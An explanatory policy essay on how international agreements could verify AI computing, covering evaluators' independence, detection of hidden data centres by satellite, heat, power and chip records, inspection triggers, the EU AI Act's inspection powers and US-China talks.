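A state cannot choose which agency inspects its nuclear plants, and it breaks a legal obligation if it shuts inspectors out. But the AI companies chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR's right to publish without a veto partly addresses this objection, since Anthropic would find it awkward to expel evaluators who could tell the public why.

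Apollo has a similar protection at OpenAI. It plans two public reports and may state in them which questions it could not assess and how any redactions affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal, just as an auditor can report a lack of evidence.

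## What would justify a search for undeclared AI computing?

Checks on declared data centres cannot find undeclared chips. To look for those, inspectors would need a reason to pick one building out of millions, and its owner could often give an innocent explanation for whatever had drawn their attention. No inspectorate has tried such a search, but researchers who map the AI industry from public sources have learned a good deal about what outsiders can see.

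### Buildings, heat and electricity

The largest AI data centres are easy to see from above. According to its *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI looks for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse can be just as big, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that it usually has lorries and loading areas around its edges instead.

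Epoch AI estimated that by 6 November 2026 its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The database focuses on large sites, mostly in the United States, and many of its leads come from company announcements and permits. A determined search might find more, but it would be looking for sites whose owners publish nothing.

Large data centres are much easier to spot in satellite images than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a test of software that looks for data centres in these images. The software recognised every one in the sample above 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the power that 10,000 H100 chips need, and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, but there is a physical reason for the result. Cooling 10,000 chips takes equipment that looks out of place on a modest building, while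 the cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A group of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

In the earlier example, 10,000 hidden chips could reach the training threshold within a year, and satellites would have a fair chance of finding a cluster that large. After two years of rapid progress in algorithms, 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model within a year, and satellites might well miss them.

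Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so infrared cameras can show whether a building is in use, but not what the chips are doing. For example, the British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a large "data centre" in Texas that belongs to a bitcoin miner. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider heat difficult to mask, but suggest that an operator could pump it into a large body of water.

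Electricity records have a similar weakness. An AI data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills, cold stores and bitcoin mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's records, and a government hiding a cluster could withhold them or generate the power itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply.

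Other sensors help mainly once inspectors suspect a particular site. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that vibration sensors could detect cooling machinery underground, but only from nearby. Intercepted internet traffic is a weak clue, since the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

A government could probably hide a cluster more easily in an ordinary industrial building than under the sea, because deliveries and staff there attract no attention. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that 100,000 H100s could run underwater, but that the builder would need specialised pressure vessels and cable-laying ships, which others could track. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think a site with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

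### Missing chips and people who talk

Sales records can show that chips are missing without showing where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million untraced, enough for 100 clusters of 10,000 chips. Most of the missing chips may well belong to small firms or have changed hands without anyone recording it. A gap in a national registry would justify questions to the last known owner, but not a search of any particular building.

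If every new chip went into a registry, inspectors would mainly have to find the chips sold before it opened. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, says those chips typically last only a few years. The commentary maintains that inspectors must still find them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

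Other records could narrow the search. Baker and colleagues suggest asking suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment where they delivered it. Wasil and colleagues would look for unusual payments and for chip imports far beyond what a region's declared sites need. But a buyer with excess chips might only be stockpiling them or planning to resell them, and a cheat could avoid producing these signs by using shell companies or older chips.

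Paper records can also be false. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites the indictment as an example of how people can fake an on-site inspection. The charges are allegations, but they give inspectors a reason to test the chips as well as read the labels.

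An employee may know what the machines are for, which no satellite can show, but may also misunderstand a project or resent a manager. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. In 2016 three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million to settle the case. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews, since a government could stop its staff from contacting inspectors. If inspectors interview everyone, nobody draws attention by talking to them.

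Foreign intelligence raises the same problems here as in nuclear cases, including selective tips and evidence that the accused cannot examine. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists it as a tool for finding covert projects, along with international search warrants and sting operations. No public record shows how reliably any of these tools would find a hidden AI cluster.

None of these signals would justify much by itself, but together they might. As an invented example, suppose that one in 1,000 large industrial buildings hides a cluster, and that 90% of the buildings with hidden clusters but only 5% of the others have a suspicious pattern of power use. A building with that pattern has about a 2% chance of hiding a cluster. If it also has a type of cooling used in 80% of buildings with hidden clusters and 4% of the others, the chance rises to about 26%. This assumes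 that the two signals are independent among buildings without clusters. Bitcoin mines tend to have both, so the second signal would add little in a region with many of them.

### Who or what should trigger an inspection?

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One state's accusation | A government with good evidence can act alone | The accuser exposes its intelligence and invites retaliation |
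| A vote | Other governments can stop a malicious request | Allies of the accused can block a justified one |
| An anomaly threshold fixed in advance | Nobody has to accuse anyone | Innocent sites can cross it, and cheats can stay below it |
| Random selection | A visit implies no suspicion | Inspectors can choose only from places they know about |

Random selection works well for checking declared chips but poorly for finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. If inspectors visited 100 of 1,325 at random each year, each site would have less than an 8% chance of a visit that year, and a cluster disguised as a factory would not be on the list they chose from.

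Under the draft treaty, inspectors would need credible information and the consensus of an Executive Council, and would then get access within 24 hours. That is much faster than a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a single council member could block an inspection to protect an ally.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University in June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new inspectorate that could inspect without an accusation or a vote. The article draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. The inspectorate's global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of rented computing, along with readings that operators volunteer. An anomaly in the data would automatically trigger the right to inspect. They argue that governments do not request challenge inspections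 when the violator has a powerful patron, so verification should not depend on a government's willingness to accuse.

With an automatic trigger, no government would have to reveal its sources or fear a retaliatory inspection request, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass nobody. A state that refused inspection would be breaking a rule that applied to everyone, which is easier to judge than a refusal to answer a rival's charge.

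But patrons are only part of the reason governments have never requested a challenge inspection. An accuser must also expect that inspectors may arrive too late to find anything, and an automatic trigger would not get them there sooner unless the rules also required faster access. The patron would also keep some influence, because governments would still have to decide how to respond if the host turned inspectors away, and the patron could protect its ally then.

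The trigger could also raise false alarms. Suppose the network monitors 1,500 large users of electricity, three of which are hidden AI clusters. If the trigger catches 80% of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 2% of the other sites each year, it produces about 2.4 correct alarms and 30 false ones, and only 7% of the inspections would find a cluster. A stricter setting that catches half the clusters and wrongly flags 0.2% of the other sites would produce 1.5 correct alarms and three false ones. The stricter setting may be better, because a 50% chance of detection would still deter a state that stood to lose three times as much from being caught as it could gain by cheating.

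An operator who wanted to cheat could also stay below a published threshold. If the limit were 10 MW, the operator could build three sites of 9 MW and train one model across them, which new training methods are making easier. Much of the data would also come from the governments and companies under scrutiny, and a cluster with its own power station would not appear in the grid data. Chip export records are harder to falsify because another country records the shipments as well.

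Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how to set the triggers. If governments had to agree on every change, a country's patron could block a change to the triggers instead of blocking an inspection. An expert secretariat could adjust the triggers as chips and algorithms improved, but governments would then be letting it decide who gets inspected. Daley warns that opponents of an agreement can present every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is impossible. He would have a jointly trusted panel test such claims, using methods agreed in advance, so that demands for more access rest on evidence. That would narrow the disagreement over where to set the triggers, but governments would still have to choose how many false alarms to accept.

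An alarm that is wrong nine times out of ten still justifies asking a building's owner for an explanation, though it is a poor reason to enter the building. An automatic trigger would therefore be easier to defend if it first required an explanation and led to access only when the explanation is inadequate.

### From a mismatch to a verdict

In a declared data centre, inspectors might investigate because a calculation gives a different answer when they repeat it. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on escalating levels of disclosure, which must end by attributing the mismatch to either technical error or malice. The paper does not specify the levels, but they might start with repeating the calculation on other machines, then move to releasing more of the records, examining the chip and questioning staff. At each step the operator would reveal more, but only about the disputed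 calculation.

Cankaya proposes testing the system first to learn what errors honest operators produce. The parties could use those results to decide when to escalate. In the earlier example, inspectors expected two false alarms a day. If honest faults are independent, ten or more in one day would occur by chance about once in 60 years. A software bug could still cause a burst of false alarms, so the operator should have a chance to identify and reproduce the bug.

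It may be impossible to guarantee one of these two endings. Records get lost, and a faulty chip may work properly when someone tests it. Nuclear safeguards allow for this, because the IAEA's Board can act if it finds that inspectors were unable to verify compliance. Without a similar third outcome, inspectors would have to either clear an operator who might be cheating or condemn one who might be honest. The method also needs a declared record to check, so it cannot help with a cluster that inspectors have just discovered.

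### The European Union's ladder

The EU's AI Act already contains graduated legal powers of this kind, although they apply to companies' AI models and not to hidden data centres. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request but does not have to suspect a violation. Before the request is sent, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

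Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance. The Office can also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

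The first ground closely resembles the IAEA's ground for a special inspection, which is that its information is not adequate. The EU can enforce its demand more easily than the IAEA can, because it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the decision in court. Experts on the scientific panel can also raise a warning without any government having to make an accusation.

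The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has used either article, partly because it does not have to announce a request for documents. Neither article would help much against a secret military project. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and its duties for model providers generally apply only to those that place a model on the EU market.

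### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Private companies own most large AI data centres, but governments own or closely regulate most nuclear sites. This difference is probably the easiest to deal with. According to the draft treaty's commentary, the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and American meat producers may not slaughter animals without a government inspector on site. Chemical inspectors also visit private factories. Staffing may be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

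The product of a training run is much harder to control than plutonium. A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and a trillion of them, at one byte each, fit on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it could with plutonium. Daley concludes that detecting a banned run after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning. Counting chips still helps because a copied model needs chips to run, but running it can take far fewer than training it did.

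Computing also leaves no residue like the uranium particles that inspectors found at Turquzabad in Iran, which came from work that had ended more than a decade earlier. An operator can wipe a computer's memory and remove the machine. Ten thousand H100s come in 1,250 servers, which weigh roughly 160 tonnes in total and would fit in about eight large lorries. The cooling plant, the power connection and the staff's memories would remain, and if the chips turned up elsewhere, inspectors might recognise them by their serial numbers. These traces could show that a data centre had existed, but probably not what it had trained.

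Finding a cluster proves less than finding a weapon, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An agreement could avoid this problem by making it a violation to leave a large cluster undeclared, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then only need to show that the cluster existed.

This would also make secrets easier to protect. The machines may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' data or military work. Daley adds that monitoring could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. He wants systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what inspectors have collected, but he considers it unproven that such systems can work against a hostile state. Inspectors can count chips without reading anything on them, and the host could cover the screens, as in a centrifuge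 factory. Inspectors would still learn the site's location and size, which a military might consider secret. The draft treaty would allow less physical access to sensitive sites, and its commentary concedes that other parties might find this unfair.

### What an "IAEA for AI" could settle

In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that computing is in some ways easier to monitor than nuclear technology. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but the most advanced chips depend on TSMC and on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. An inspectorate that everyone regarded as competent and neutral could track the largest data centres and audit them against basic safety standards, so that each competitor would know the others were meeting them.

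Brundage thinks such a body would struggle with what he calls the "last mile". Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the United States and Israel still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. AI inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the top 1,000, and might not notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature. He also thinks the time between a decision to cheat and a dangerous result could be hours or even seconds for some changes to an AI system, though he stresses that nobody knows. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep that time at around a year.

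His main conclusion is that establishing the facts does not determine what governments do about them. The IAEA's findings on Iran's enrichment were widely accepted, and the bombing happened anyway. This limits what anyone should expect from an inspectorate, but it is a weak argument against having one, since without reliable facts governments would have to act on suspicion.

### Where talks between governments stand

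No government has accepted inspections of its AI computing by another. The most prominent talks are between the United States and China. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. It is unclear whether verification is on the agenda. The incident channel does not give either side a right to check what the other reports.

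Daley describes a modest agreement that might suit two rivals who both intend to keep developing AI. Each would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but the agreement would not limit what either could build. A technical secretariat would compare the declarations with chip inventories and request access if they did not match. He thinks this is plausible only if neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent, because a country that expected to win outright would gain little by warning its rival.

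Scientists could begin testing monitoring methods before diplomats reach an agreement. Daley suggests that government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent experts test what each one can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. The scientists who prepared the nuclear test-ban network had two decades for this kind of work, and he doubts there will be nearly as much time for AI.
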